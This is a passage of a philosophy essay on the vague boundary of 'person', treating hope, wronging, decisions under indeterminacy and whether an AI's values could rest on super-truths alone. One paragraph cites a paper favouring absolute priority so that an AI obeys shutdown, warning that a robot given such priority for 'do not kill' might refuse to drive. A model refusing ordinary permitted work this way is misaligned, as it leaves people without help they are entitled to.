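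They might hope that she will soon understand more, but that would be a precise change. They might also want a hospital to classify her as a person because it would then treat her better. MacFarlane mentions a film about villagers who carried material to the top of a hill so that it would pass 1,000 feet and count as a mountain on official maps. The villagers cared how the maps would classify the hill, but that is also a precise fact.

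A defender of personhood might answer that caring about personhood is the same as caring about capacities. In a parallel dispute over survival, which Williams examines, David Lewis argued against Derek Parfit that because personal identity can be indeterminate, caring about it can amount to caring about psychological connectedness. The counting view has a similar result for personhood if the thresholds are weighted equally, because the weight of a being's claim then rises with its capacities across the borderline range. But then the capacities determine how much we should care, and there is nothing beyond them to hope for.

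### From wronging to personhood

The moral use of "person" is harder to treat this way. Suppose a woman has done something to the being at 4 that would wrong anything that can be wronged. She knows every precise fact but still cares whether she wronged it, as Darryl cares whether he mistreated his daughter. One might then argue as follows.

1. It is rational for her to care, for its own sake, whether she wronged the being.
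2. If the being is a person, she wronged it.
3. So it is rational for her to care, for its own sake, whether the being is a person.

The argument is invalid. A man may care about survival for its own sake and know that he will die if he has drunk hemlock. He will then care whether he has drunk it, but only because he wants to live.

The model shows how much of the conclusion we can keep. Eight ordered pairs of thresholds for "can be wronged" and "person" are consistent with the link between the two terms. Suppose the woman assumes that one pair is correct and thinks each of the eight is equally likely to be. She assigns a utility of −9 to wronging the being and 0 to not wronging it, and cares about nothing else.

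| Wronging begins at | Personhood begins at | Number of pairs | Did she wrong the being at 4? | Is it a person? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 4 | 2 | yes | yes | −9 |
| 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | 4 | yes | no | −9 |
| 5 | 5 or 6 | 2 | no | no | 0 |

If the being is a person, her utility is −9. If it isn't, she wronged it on four of the remaining six pairs, so her expected utility is −6. So she prefers that it not be a person, although the precise facts are the same either way, and this preference violates Bacon's rule. But if she knew that she had wronged the being, she wouldn't care whether it was a person, since her utility would be −9 in both cases. She cares about its personhood only as evidence of whether she wronged it, just as the woman waiting for her test result cares about the test only as evidence.

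The weights don't affect this conclusion. She wronged the being on every pair on which it is a person, so as long as she thinks she may not have wronged it, she has reason to hope that it isn't a person. This derivative concern disappears for the being at 5. That being can be wronged on all eight pairs, so she knows that she wronged it, and whether it is a person makes no further difference. The same is true of every borderline person in the revised model that makes room for Tooley's kitten.

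A two-way link would do more. In his draft, Spencer stipulates that Darryl mistreated his daughter if and only if he looked away for impermissibly long. Given the precise facts, Darryl can't care about one without caring about the other. Tooley's definition of a person as a being with a serious right to life can create a similar link. Suppose someone painlessly kills a borderline person without a strong justification, and the killing could wrong the being only by violating its right to life. Then the killer wronged the being if and only if it was a person, which removes the middle row of the table. Caring whether one wronged the being is then the same as caring whether it was a person, so "person" follows the same pattern as permissibility here.

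This makes personhood matter because of what people owe one another, and it doesn't extend easily to deaths for which nobody is responsible. If a borderline person dies of natural causes, nobody has violated its right to life. The death might still be worse if the being was a person, but its capacities, its relationships and the future it lost are the same on every sharpening, and it isn't clear what else would make the death worse.

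It is easy to mistake moral uncertainty for concern about a vague boundary, even where somebody has acted. A couple who have had their frozen embryos destroyed may be unable to decide between Warren's view and Larmer's, and so hope that the embryos weren't persons. To isolate the vagueness, suppose instead that they are sure a person begins to exist at fertilisation, and that a clinic destroyed an egg while fertilisation was under way. They know the position of every molecule. They can then hope only that the process had not gone quite far enough, though there is no reason to draw the line at one millisecond rather than the next. Some people would still find this hope natural, because a right to life depends on the answer. Others would find it as odd as hoping that the threshold for pain is high. On the gap view, there is no such answer for the couple to hope for.

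## How to act toward a borderline person

Someone may see no point in hoping that a borderline being is a person, but still have to decide whether to end its life. Williams introduces this kind of problem with an example about a promise. At a party you said something to Mary about voting for her as party president, and you have since learned that her rival Fred has much better policies. You remember exactly what you said and how drunk you were. But your words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. Even if you are certain that you ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised to, you may still have no idea how to vote.

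A rule against killing innocent persons creates the same problem, because "killing", "innocent" and "person" are all vague. A doctor may know everything about the being at 5 in the earlier model and still be unable to tell from the rule whether she may end its life. Exceptions to the rule don't help, because the problem remains whenever none of them applies. Williams asks what advice the doctor could act on when it is unsettled what she objectively ought to do.

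### When no fact is missing

McBrayer compares a foetus in the borderline range, as the epistemic view understands it, to a derelict building that people move into on an unknown day in spring. He argues that his case for caution isn't an argument from ignorance, because we do know that a person begins to exist at some moment in that range. He says supervaluationism is different because, on that view, the word "person" is unsettled there and nobody is ignorant of anything.

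A supervaluationist also knows that there is a first moment at which a person exists, since this holds on every sharpening and is therefore super-true. But while the building's owner can say of any spring day that people may have arrived by then, a defender of gaps can't say of a moment in the borderline range that it may be true that a person exists by then, because she already knows that it isn't true. This is why Williams sees no plausible way for somebody who accepts truth-value gaps to treat such cases as ordinary uncertainty.

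Williams (2013), in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, compares unsettled survival with a chance of survival, using a machine called the Cabinet, borrowed from Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha enters the Cabinet and somebody called Omega comes out, so altered that it is unsettled whether Omega is Alpha. Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers to pay Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha, who cares only about himself, gives up a hundred dollars he would otherwise spend on a last party. A second machine has a 50 per cent chance of letting Alpha through unharmed and a 50 per cent chance of destroying him and producing somebody else. Williams gives both machines the same illustrative values.

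| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha | Expected value with a 50 per cent chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha invests | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Alpha refuses | 10 | −90 | −40 |

With the second machine, Alpha should invest. With the Cabinet, he faces the same four outcomes but has no probabilities to weight them by. The doctor is in the same position, except that her columns are "the being is a person" and "the being is not a person".

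### Expected moral value

One could reply that the doctor should find some weights and treat the case as a risk after all. Dunaway (2017), in *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning*, argues that we can't escape ethical vagueness and finds it attractive to maximise expected moral value when we meet it. Suppose that ending the life of the being at 5 loses 90 units of value if it is a person and none if it isn't. If the doctor is two-thirds confident that it is a person, the expected loss is 60 units, and she should end its life only for something worth more than 60. Many people would welcome this result, since it gives a borderline person some protection, but less than an adult has.

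The idea's recommendation depends on where the two thirds comes from, and Dunaway accepts that it varies with the true theory of vagueness. The epistemic view is the simplest source, because on that view there is a hidden fact about whether the being is a person, and the doctor can be more or less confident about it. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends this view and also argues that thinking about the sorites can improve normative ethics. The counting view could supply weights too, if our confidence should match the share of sharpenings. On the gap view, the doctor should have no confidence in either answer, so both columns get a weight of zero and ending the being's life has the same expected badness as crushing a pebble.

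Even if there is a hidden fact about whether a being is a person, we may not be able to use expected value to decide how to act. Suppose one act is worth 1 if the being is a person and 0 if it isn't, our confidence is evenly split between the two, and another act is certain to be worth 0.8. If our uncertainty is like the building owner's, the first act has an expected value of 0.5, and we should choose the other. But Williams thinks that uncertainty about what is valuable, unlike uncertainty about the facts, shouldn't enter the calculation. If our uncertainty about personhood is uncertainty about what is valuable, the first act is worth either 1 or 0, and we are not in a position to know which act to choose. He is inclined to think that on the epistemic view it is uncertainty about the facts, but he knows of no compelling argument either way.

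Dougherty notes that the epistemic view could weaken the motive for caution. If the view is right, it could be permissible to kill one embryo to save a cat but impermissible to kill another that is only microscopically more developed. Somebody who came to believe this might stop thinking that there is a huge moral difference between permissible and impermissible killing. She would then have less reason to take care not to cross the line by accident.

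Williams thinks an idea from Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron is a better basis than the epistemic view for treating these cases as ordinary uncertainty, because the epistemic view has trouble with moral words whose boundaries don't shift with usage. Barnes and Cameron hold that it can be unsettled in the world itself whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, and that we should still be uncertain about it in the everyday way. This attitude is harder to take toward a borderline person. We can wait and see about the trains, but nothing that happens later will settle whether the being at 5 was a person today.

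Maximizing expected value also makes close decisions too easy. Williams describes somebody with a bag of goods who can't decide between a charity for the homeless and one for the arts. If the two options had equal expected value, one more penny for either charity would settle the matter. But the penny would leave her just as torn, as Ruth Chang has pointed out about such choices. Similarly, if the doctor can't decide between saving a borderline person's life and saving an adult's hand, it seems she still won't be able to decide when she learns that she can save a fingernail as well.

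### Three rules and two choices

Other rules for the doctor don't require a probability that the being is a person. A lenient rule lets her do anything that is not definitely wrong, while a strict rule lets her do only what is definitely permissible. A third rule requires her to choose the act that is permissible to the highest degree, which a supervaluationist can understand as the act permissible on the largest share of sharpenings.

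Williams tests such rules on the case of someone who has promised to bring a bower bird something blue. If she has to choose, she should surely bring a blue spoon rather than a greenish-blue fork, and that fork rather than a red knife.

We can set up the same pair of choices for persons. Suppose the last place on a rescue helicopter must go to a person, and the pilot can't leave it empty. On one flight she has to choose between a healthy adult and the being at 5, and on another between the being at 5 and a crate of files.

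| Rule | The adult or the being at 5 | The being at 5 or the crate |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: do anything that is not definitely wrong | either | the being at 5 |
| Strict: do only what is definitely permissible | the adult | neither |
| Choose what is permissible to the highest degree | the adult (1 against 2/3) | the being at 5 (2/3 against 0) |

The lenient rule fails on the first flight because it lets the pilot take the being at 5 and leave the adult behind. It is unsettled whether taking the being breaks the rule, so taking it isn't definitely wrong. On the second flight, taking the being isn't definitely permissible and taking the crate is definitely wrong. The strict rule fails here because it forbids both, even though the pilot has to take one.

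Williams thinks a defender of truth-value gaps has to prefer the lenient rule. When every option is unsettled, as with the two charities, the lenient rule permits either one, while the strict rule permits neither, which is advice a person can't follow. But defenders of gaps who adopt the lenient rule have no explanation of why the bower bird should get the spoon.

They might add a principle of caution to morality itself. Some people hold that if it is wrong to bring something about, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about. Williams notes that one could extend this from risk to indeterminacy, and refers to a discussion by Roy Sorensen that bears on abortion. If it is wrong to kill a person, it would then also be wrong to kill a borderline person, even if there is no unknown fact about whether they are a person. But this principle would protect borderline persons as fully as adults, and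 if both Warren's and Larmer's ways of sharpening "person" are admissible, it would forbid abortion from conception onwards. It also fails on the second flight, as the strict rule does, because whichever one the pilot takes, she won't definitely have given the place to a person.

Alternatively, a defender of truth-value gaps could restate the original rules so that only definite persons count. This would settle what the doctor may do, but it would leave borderline persons outside those rules.

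Williams concludes that the rule of choosing the highest degree does best among the views that depart from the classical account of truth. It gives the right answer on both flights, and it works here without a precise measure of the sharpenings. The adult is a person on every sharpening, the being on some and the crate on none, so any reasonable way of weighting the sharpenings ranks the adult first, the being second and the crate last.

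### A cheaper treatment

The rule does worse when there is a middle option. Suppose a hospital with a small fund can spend it all on restoring the being at 5 to full health, buy a cheaper treatment that keeps it alive in poor health, or leave it untreated and spend the fund on minor benefits for other patients. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity they leave out any value the being's life has if it is not a person.

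| Option | If the being is a person | If it is not | Share of sharpenings on which this is best | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | 150 | 0 | 2/3 | 100 |
| Cheaper treatment | 141 | 51 | 0 | 111 |
| No treatment | 60 | 60 | 1/3 | 60 |

Suppose also that only the best option is permissible. The cheaper treatment is then definitely wrong, since it is second best whether or not the being is a person. The highest-degree rule recommends the full treatment. The lenient rule permits either the full treatment or none, and the strict rule permits no option. Most hospital managers would probably choose the cheaper treatment, but only expected value favours it, because it is never far from the best.

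The corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty is to do whatever is most likely to be objectively permissible. Williams concedes that this rule is "quite natural" but wrong, because of cases with this structure. If a doctor knows that one of two drugs will cure a patient and the other will kill him, but not which is which, the doctor should give him a third that certainly helps a little. It isn't obvious that the same holds when nothing is unknown. One could argue that the cheaper treatment is a hedge, and that a hospital with no missing fact has nothing to hedge against. Yet it would be strange to call the cheaper treatment wrong when nobody can say which of the other two is right.

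*Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, by Horton and Ross, offers a newer theory meant to cover people who give some credence to indeterminate theories of value. On their view, the permissible options are those that maximise expected utility relative to permissible preferences. Whether the hospital could buy the cheaper treatment would then depend on which preferences about borderline persons are permissible.

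### Making up one's mind

Williams's own proposal belongs to classical supervaluationism, on which exactly one sharpening is correct but it is indeterminate which. When it is unsettled what you ought to do, you have to make up your mind. This is more than picking between equally good options, such as two identical tins in a shop. If you decide to vote for Mary, you resolve to treat that kind of remark as a promise in future, and in doing so you judge that it was one. You have no grounds for this judgement that would have ruled out the opposite one.

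In the model, deciding whether a borderline being is a person rules out some of the sharpenings. If the doctor decides that the being at 5 is not a person, only the threshold of 6 remains, so she must also decide that the being at 4 is not a person. If she decides that the being at 5 is a person, the thresholds 4 and 5 both remain, so she still has to decide about the being at 4 when she meets it.

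Officially, the proposal, like the lenient rule, permits every act that is not definitely wrong. Williams thinks he can justify this but a defender of gaps can't. Suppose the doctor ends the life of the being at 5, and a colleague takes no position on whether it was a person. The colleague can't condemn her for killing a person without giving up his neutrality and judging that it was one, and that judgement would be as groundless as hers. But on the gap view, a neutral colleague can say that it isn't true that she acted permissibly, and the doctor has to agree.

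This immunity may not reassure the doctor much, since the people most likely to object are those who take a position. Williams agrees that she should feel uneasy, and in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* uses the same theory to explain choices between conflicting values. Once she has decided, the doctor believes that she acted rightly. But she knows that she could just as easily have decided the other way, which she now believes would have been wrong. So she has to regard the process that led her to the right act as unreliable.

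For Williams, unreliability is a fault in the agent, not in what she does, just as an unreliable coffee machine sometimes makes excellent coffee. Good agents avoid having to decide this way when they can, so the pilot should take the adult on the first flight, which is the only reliable way to act permissibly. On the second flight she can at best do the right thing unreliably, so she takes the being at 5 and feels uneasy.

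The explanation gives the right answers, but it oddly places the fault in the pilot's character rather than in her action. If she left the adult behind for the sake of the being at 5, the adult's family would complain about what she did to him. They would hardly be satisfied to hear that she had done nothing impermissible but had a defect of character.

It does restore some of the caution that McBrayer's owner shows. If a researcher can end an experiment on an embryo either while the embryo is definitely not a person or some weeks later, when it is a borderline person, she has a reason to end it early, just as the owner has a reason to demolish his building in winter. Her reason doesn't require a hidden fact about the later embryo. But this caution doesn't help a woman who learns she is pregnant only when the foetus is already a borderline person, because she can no longer avoid a choice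 of this kind.

### Whether the decision binds

Williams argues that once someone makes up their mind, they have to stick to that decision in later choices, because deciding one way today and the other way tomorrow can leave them definitely worse off. Suppose the hospital can pay 10 units now to reserve a treatment for the being at 5, and must pay 50 more next month to use it. Saving its life is worth 150 units if the being is a person and nothing otherwise.

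| What the hospital does | If the being is a person | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reserve the treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Reserves it and uses it | 90 | −60 |
| Reserves it but doesn't use it | −10 | −10 |

Reserving the treatment is right if the being is a person, and not using it next month is right if the being is not a person, so neither choice is definitely wrong. But a hospital that does both has wasted 10 units on every sharpening. The lenient rule permits this when applied to each choice separately. Williams observes that we can also apply the ordinary theory of choice to whole plans, which makes it definitely wrong to plan to reserve the treatment and then not use it. This doesn't quite cover a hospital that reserved the treatment in good faith and changed its mind, since it never had that plan.

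In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), Sarah Moss objects to Williams's theory. She holds that no requirement of rationality is essentially about how a person's states at different times fit together. What it is rational for the doctor to do next month depends on what she is like then, so an earlier decision can't bind her merely because she made it. Moss proposes other theories of action under indeterminacy that are consistent with this view.

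The hospital's second choice shows why her position is attractive. By then the 10 units are gone whatever the doctor does, and it is usually a mistake to use something only because you have paid for it. The doctor might also have forgotten the first decision, or a colleague might have made it. A theory on which only the present matters could let her do whatever isn't definitely wrong at the time. A more demanding theory could require her to act on her current judgement about the being, but leave her free to revise it. Both allow her to waste the 10 units. But people who change their minds often waste money without being irrational at any point, as when someone buys a piano and then loses interest in music.

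Williams's comparison with conflicting values gives Moss some support. A donor who gives to the arts this week and to the homeless next week doesn't seem to have broken a commitment. But Chang thinks such choices do bind us, for much the same reason as Williams.

There is a further reason to treat borderline persons consistently, which doesn't depend on who is right about rationality over time. Suppose the doctor treats one newborn twin as a person on Monday but refuses to treat the other as one on Tuesday, although the twins have exactly the same capacities. No admissible sharpening makes both verdicts true, and the second twin has a complaint even if the doctor sincerely changed her mind overnight. The twin would have the same complaint if a different doctor had been on duty on Tuesday. Making up one's mind, as Williams describes it, binds only the person who does it, so two doctors could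 both follow his advice and still treat the twins differently. A hospital could prevent this by adopting one threshold for all its staff, and it could defend the policy as fair without claiming that the threshold is correct.

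## Whether an AI's values could rest on super-truths alone

An AI system that made decisions in thousands of hospitals would need a consistent policy on borderline persons even more than a single hospital does. But its developers might hesitate to impose one threshold on so many people who would reject it. They could try to give the system only values that hold on every admissible sharpening of "person", hoping it would take no side on borderline cases. Nobody appears to have published this proposal, though some recent research on AI has a similar structure.

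Developers could base an AI's values on super-truths alone in at least three ways. Under a truth-centric rule, the AI would give weight to a being as a person only if it is true that the being is a person, which on the gap view means super-true. Under a unanimity ranking, the AI would rank one outcome above another only if every admissible sharpening does. Or the developers could adopt super-true conditionals, such as "if it is a person, it can be wronged", as constraints on the AI's other judgements. These approaches lead to different decisions even in simple cases.

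### Blue things and truly blue things

Williams illustrates truth-centric rules with a bower bird that cares only about how many blue things there are. Suppose there are 10 clearly blue things and no borderline ones. The bird can peck right to make one more blue thing, peck left to make two borderline blue things, or not peck at all. Pecking right brings the total to 11. Pecking left brings it to 12 if the borderline things are blue and leaves it at 10 if they aren't, so it is unsettled which way the bird should peck.

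Suppose the bird cares instead about how many things there are *of which it is true* that they are blue. On a classical account of truth, this equals the number of blue things. On the gap view, it isn't true that the borderline things are blue, so pecking left leaves the total at 10 and the bird should clearly peck right. Other theories of truth give other totals; for a degree view, Williams adds up the degrees to which things are blue.

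| View of borderline claims | Total if the bird pecks left | What the bird should do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false (gap view) | 10 | peck right |
| Both true and false | 12 | peck left |
| True to degree 0.6 | 11.2 | peck left |
| True to degree 0.4 | 10.8 | peck right |
| True or false, with no fact as to which | 10 or 12 | unsettled |

If an AI's values mentioned truth in this way, a dispute in the philosophy of language would decide whether borderline persons counted for nothing, for as much as anyone else, or for something in between. Williams doesn't claim that a defender of gaps has to adopt the truth-centric version. Both versions are available, and anyone who prefers one needs a reason. Classical supervaluationists can't distinguish them, because on their view something is a person if and only if it is true that it is one. They would have to write "definitely" into the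 AI's values and explain why only definite persons matter.

Prohibitions can be divided in the same way. Williams distinguishes three rules about promises: do not break one, never let it be true that you break one, and make what you promised true. We can do the same with killing. "Never let it be true that you have killed a person" allows an AI to end the life of the being at 5, whereas "make sure it is true that you have killed no person" forbids it. Both rules concern only what is true, but the first gives borderline persons no protection and the second gives them as much as an adult has.

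Truth-centric rules also don't extend naturally to conflicts between values, such as choosing between a charity for the arts and one for the homeless. Higher-order vagueness affects these rules just as it affects a hospital policy of protecting only definite persons.

### Two borderline beings or one adult

Suppose an AI system controls a rescue drone that can make one more trip. Option A saves two beings who score 5 on the earlier scale. They have the same capacities, so on every admissible sharpening either both are persons or neither is. Option B saves one healthy adult. For simplicity, suppose the AI cares only about how many persons it saves.

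| What the drone saves | Persons saved if the threshold is 4 | If it is 5 | If it is 6 | Definite persons saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two beings at 5 (option A) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 beings at 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| One healthy adult (option B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A crate of files | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the truth-centric rule, the AI should choose B. Many people would agree when A saves two borderline beings, but the rule gives the same answer when A saves 1,000, because it counts each of them as zero. It also gives the AI no reason to save the 1,000 beings rather than the crate. A unanimity ranking puts neither option above the other, whether A saves two beings or 1,000, because A saves more persons on thresholds 4 and 5 and B saves more on threshold 6.

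The last column of the table matches the column for threshold 6. So the truth-centric rule gives borderline persons the same weight they would have if they were definitely not persons. Developers who adopted it to avoid choosing a threshold would in effect have chosen the strictest one. They could equally have told the AI to ignore a being only if it is true that the being is *not* a person. That rule also relies only on super-truths, and it matches the column for threshold 4.

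A defender of the truth-centric rule can reply that an AI should care about more than persons. It is super-true in the model that the being at 5 has interests and can be wronged, so similar rules for "has interests" and "can be wronged" would protect it from cruelty. But it would still have no more protection than an animal with the same interests. Someone who agrees with Bacon that only precise matters are worth caring about for their own sake could leave "person" out of the AI's values and have the AI value capacities directly. The developers would then have to decide how much each capacity is worth, which is almost as contentious as deciding what counts as a person.

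Another repair is to count borderline persons only as a tie-break. The AI would first compare how many definite persons each option saves, and consider borderline persons only if those numbers were equal. It would then save the 1,000 beings rather than the crate, but would still abandon all of them for one adult. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, recommend this kind of absolute priority to make an AI obey a shutdown instruction regardless of what else it could achieve. They think it works there because the instruction is fairly clear. They warn that a robot that gave the same priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive a car, since every drive carries some risk of killing somebody. Because the boundary of "person" is so unclear, giving definite persons absolute priority seems unwise.

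### One person, but neither in particular

The truth-centric rule agrees with one of the sharpenings in the drone example, but it may agree with none when sharpenings differ about which trait matters. Suppose there are only two admissible sharpenings of "person", one that requires feeling and one that requires speech. A silent being that feels and an unfeeling being that speaks are in the same room, and both will die if an AI system opens a valve to save a warehouse.

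| Sentence | Feeling required | Speech required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The silent being is a person" | true | false | unsettled |
| "The unfeeling being is a person" | false | true | unsettled |
| "If the valve opens, exactly one person dies" | true | true | super-true |
| "Somebody who dies is definitely a person" | false | false | super-false |

If the AI counts only definite persons, it gets 0. Yet "exactly one person dies" is super-true, so the count is wrong on every sharpening. An AI that followed the truth-centric rule would open the valve to save the warehouse, even though a rule against killing persons definitely forbids this.

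The mistake concerns the scope of "definitely". "Definitely, exactly one of them is a person" is true, but "exactly one of them is definitely a person" is false. The earlier claim that some score is the first at which a being is a person has the same structure, but here a life depends on whether the AI considers the general claim or only its instances.

One could repair the count by using the largest number *n* for which it is true that at least *n* persons are affected.

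| Who is affected | Definite persons | True that at least this many persons are affected | True that at most this many are |
|---|---|---|---|
| One healthy adult | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The silent being and the unfeeling being | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two beings at 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,000 beings at 5 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The repaired count is right about the valve but still gives 0 for the 1,000 beings. It also depends on how we group the victims. If the AI kills the silent being on Monday and the unfeeling one on Tuesday, each death counts as 0, although the two together count as 1. An AI that checked its decisions one at a time would therefore miss that it had killed a person.

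In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome describes a choice with this structure, based on Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France. The student can stay with his mother, who needs him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. On the first day a fairly safe route is open, but he decides to stay. By the next day that route has closed, and he sets off by a more dangerous one. If it is vague whether staying is better than either journey, neither decision is definitely wrong. But the safe journey is better than the dangerous one, so on every sharpening of "better", either the safe journey was better than staying, which makes his first choice wrong, or staying was better than the dangerous journey, which makes his second choice wrong. It is therefore definitely true that he made a wrong choice.

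Broome adds that permissibility comes in degrees here, and that the student should be less inclined to leave by the dangerous route than by the safe one. But he denies that the student must be wrong to leave on the second day once the first choice can't be undone, because the first choice may have been the mistake. An AI that blocked only definitely wrong acts would likewise allow both decisions, and afterwards nobody could say which one it should have blocked.

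### Ranking what every sharpening ranks

A unanimity ranking avoids the mistake about the valve because it compares whole outcomes, one sharpening at a time. Opening the valve kills one person whichever trait we require for personhood. If a person's life is worth more than a warehouse, leaving the valve closed is better than opening it on both sharpenings, and therefore ranks higher.

Economists have long worked with rankings that have gaps. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, imagines a man called Ashraf who can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill nobody, or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere. After all the reasoning he can do, Ashraf may find neither outcome at least as good as the other, but be sure that both are better than the destruction of all Iraq. Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal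 if no other option is better. Ashraf has no optimal option, but he can sensibly choose either of the two maximal ones and should choose nothing worse. Sen makes the same point about politics, where Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could agree that slavery had to end even though Smith would probably have wanted more room for markets afterwards than she did.

*Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) develops Sen's approach for policies on which people disagree about how much inequality matters, such as responses to a pandemic. It builds on "multi-utility" representations, in which one option ranks above another when every utility function in a set ranks it higher. If each utility function in the set corresponds to a sharpening of "person", we get a unanimity ranking for the drone.

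Whether saving 1,000 beings at 5 ranks above saving the crate depends on how the ranking is defined. One definition requires every sharpening to rank the better option strictly higher. Saving the beings fails this test because it is no better than saving the crate when the threshold is 6. It passes if we require only that at least one sharpening ranks it higher and none ranks saving the crate higher, which economists call Pareto dominance. This weaker definition also ranks saving a being at 5 above saving a being at 4, because the being at 4 meets fewer of the thresholds.

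Even with this change, the ranking still favors the adults in the rescue. No number of borderline beings can outrank one adult, because they are always worth nothing on threshold 6. 1,000 adults also outrank 1,000 borderline beings, since the two groups tie on thresholds 4 and 5 and the adults win on 6. This asymmetry seems right, and it is much weaker than under the truth-centric rule, where a single adult outranks all 1,000 borderline beings.

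Sen and Broome would describe the missing comparisons differently. For Sen, "Nineveh's destruction is at least as bad as the murders" and its converse can both be plainly false. Broome calls this hard incommensurateness, and he argues that "better" has only the soft kind, which is just vagueness. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out the hard kind. The drone's choice is of the soft kind, whoever is right about "better" in general. On each threshold one option saves more persons, so it is super-true that one option is better, but unsettled which. Whichever option the AI chooses, it can't claim that no better one was available.

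Sen also separates gaps that more information could fill from gaps that would survive any amount of it. A developer could reasonably tell an AI to keep investigating gaps of the first kind. The gap between A and B would remain even if the AI had a complete record of every being's capacities. Only removing sharpenings from the admissible set would close it, and adding sharpenings would create gaps in many more choices. If both Warren's and Larmer's theories supplied admissible sharpenings, the ranking would hardly ever cover a choice between saving an embryo and saving something else of value.

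### Conditionals as constraints

Developers who adopted only super-true conditionals wouldn't have to rank anything. But one of the two ways an AI could use a conditional leads back to the truth-centric rule. If the system applies "if it is a person, do not kill it" only after establishing that the being is a person, the rule will never protect a borderline person, because the system will never establish that it is one.

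The AI could instead use conditionals to restrict which judgements it combines. It might treat the two beings at 5 as persons or as non-persons, but it would have to treat them alike. If it treated the being at 4 as a person, it would have to treat the being at 5 as one too, and accept that it could wrong them both. In the valve case, it would have to count exactly one of the two beings as a person, so it could not reach a total of 0. A system that answered each question separately might easily break these constraints. But they don't help the drone choose between A and B, since the AI could satisfy them by treating both beings at 5 as persons and choosing A, or by treating neither as a person and choosing B.

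The set of all super-truths would give an AI consistent but incomplete guidance. The set is consistent because all its members are true on every admissible sharpening, and no sharpening makes a contradiction true. It is also closed under logic, since anything that follows from super-truths is true on every admissible sharpening and is therefore super-true. But the set is incomplete, because it contains neither a sentence nor its negation wherever two admissible sharpenings disagree about that sentence. List and colleagues describe the same combination of properties for any collection of perspectives that disagree.

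Suppose an AI adds judgements of its own until it has an answer to every question, and its answers are consistent with one another and with all the super-truths. If there are finitely many sharpenings, its answers must match one of them exactly. Otherwise, for each of the three thresholds in the model, the AI would have given an answer that is false on that threshold. Joining those three answers with "and" would produce a claim that is false on every threshold. The negation of that claim would be super-true, so the AI would have contradicted a super-truth. A system that respects every super-truth and leaves no question open has therefore adopted a sharpening, whether or not its developers intended it to.

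### Agreement in AI research

The best-known ancestor of the idea in AI is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. This requires agreement between people, whereas super-truth requires agreement between sharpenings of a word. Better-informed people might all settle on the same threshold for "person", or they might disagree for reasons unrelated to vagueness. A developer would also have to specify whose wishes to extrapolate, and one who answered "every person's" would still have to decide whether borderline persons count.

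Research on learning rewards offers a closer parallel. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) studies how to infer players' rewards from their behaviour. Often several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, and the paper keeps the whole set rather than forcing a single estimate. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures how far human feedback narrows such a set. Each choice of reward weights is a point on a disk, and feedback rules out parts of the disk. The fraction that remains shows how ambiguous the reward still is. In the paper's examples, this fraction depends on which features of a situation the feedback lets the learner compare, not on how much feedback there is. Similarly, a million answers about adults and pebbles would not narrow the thresholds for "person".

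An AI could build a unanimity ranking from a set of reward functions as easily as from a set of sharpenings. But the research on reward functions assumes that one of them is true and that the evidence has not identified it, so better feedback could rule out the false ones. If supervaluationists are right, people could decide against a threshold of 4, but no feedback could show that it is false, because the matter is unsettled either in speakers' usage or in the moral facts.

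In constitutional AI, developers write principles in ordinary language and train a model to judge its own answers by them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this method doesn't deal with the vagueness of the principles. Telling a model to be "just" may work well in familiar situations, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do in new ones. The paper suggests that combining such principles with examples might help.

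In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models and asked five other language models whether answers from real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent. If we treated the five models as sharpenings and acted only where they were unanimous, these 20 rules would usually give no guidance.

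The models are imperfect stand-ins for sharpenings, since a model that disagrees may have made a mistake. He and his colleagues also measure disagreement by entropy, which depends on how the votes divide. A four-to-one split has an entropy of about 0.72 bits and a three-to-two split about 0.97, whereas a unanimity ranking treats both alike. In this respect their method is closer to the counting view.

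They propose two ways to reduce disagreement. One is to tell the models which style of interpretation to use, such as reading the text narrowly or reading its purpose broadly. The other is to rewrite the rule until different interpreters agree. Both make an AI more predictable, which matters a great deal. But for a word like "person", agreement is too easy to achieve. Interpreters would almost always agree on how to apply a rule that only registered citizens count as persons, yet the rule would exclude millions of people who are persons on every admissible sharpening. Even a rewritten rule that respected all the clear cases would have to either count the being at 5 as a person or exclude it, and the entropy would be equally low either way.

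### When the AI has to act

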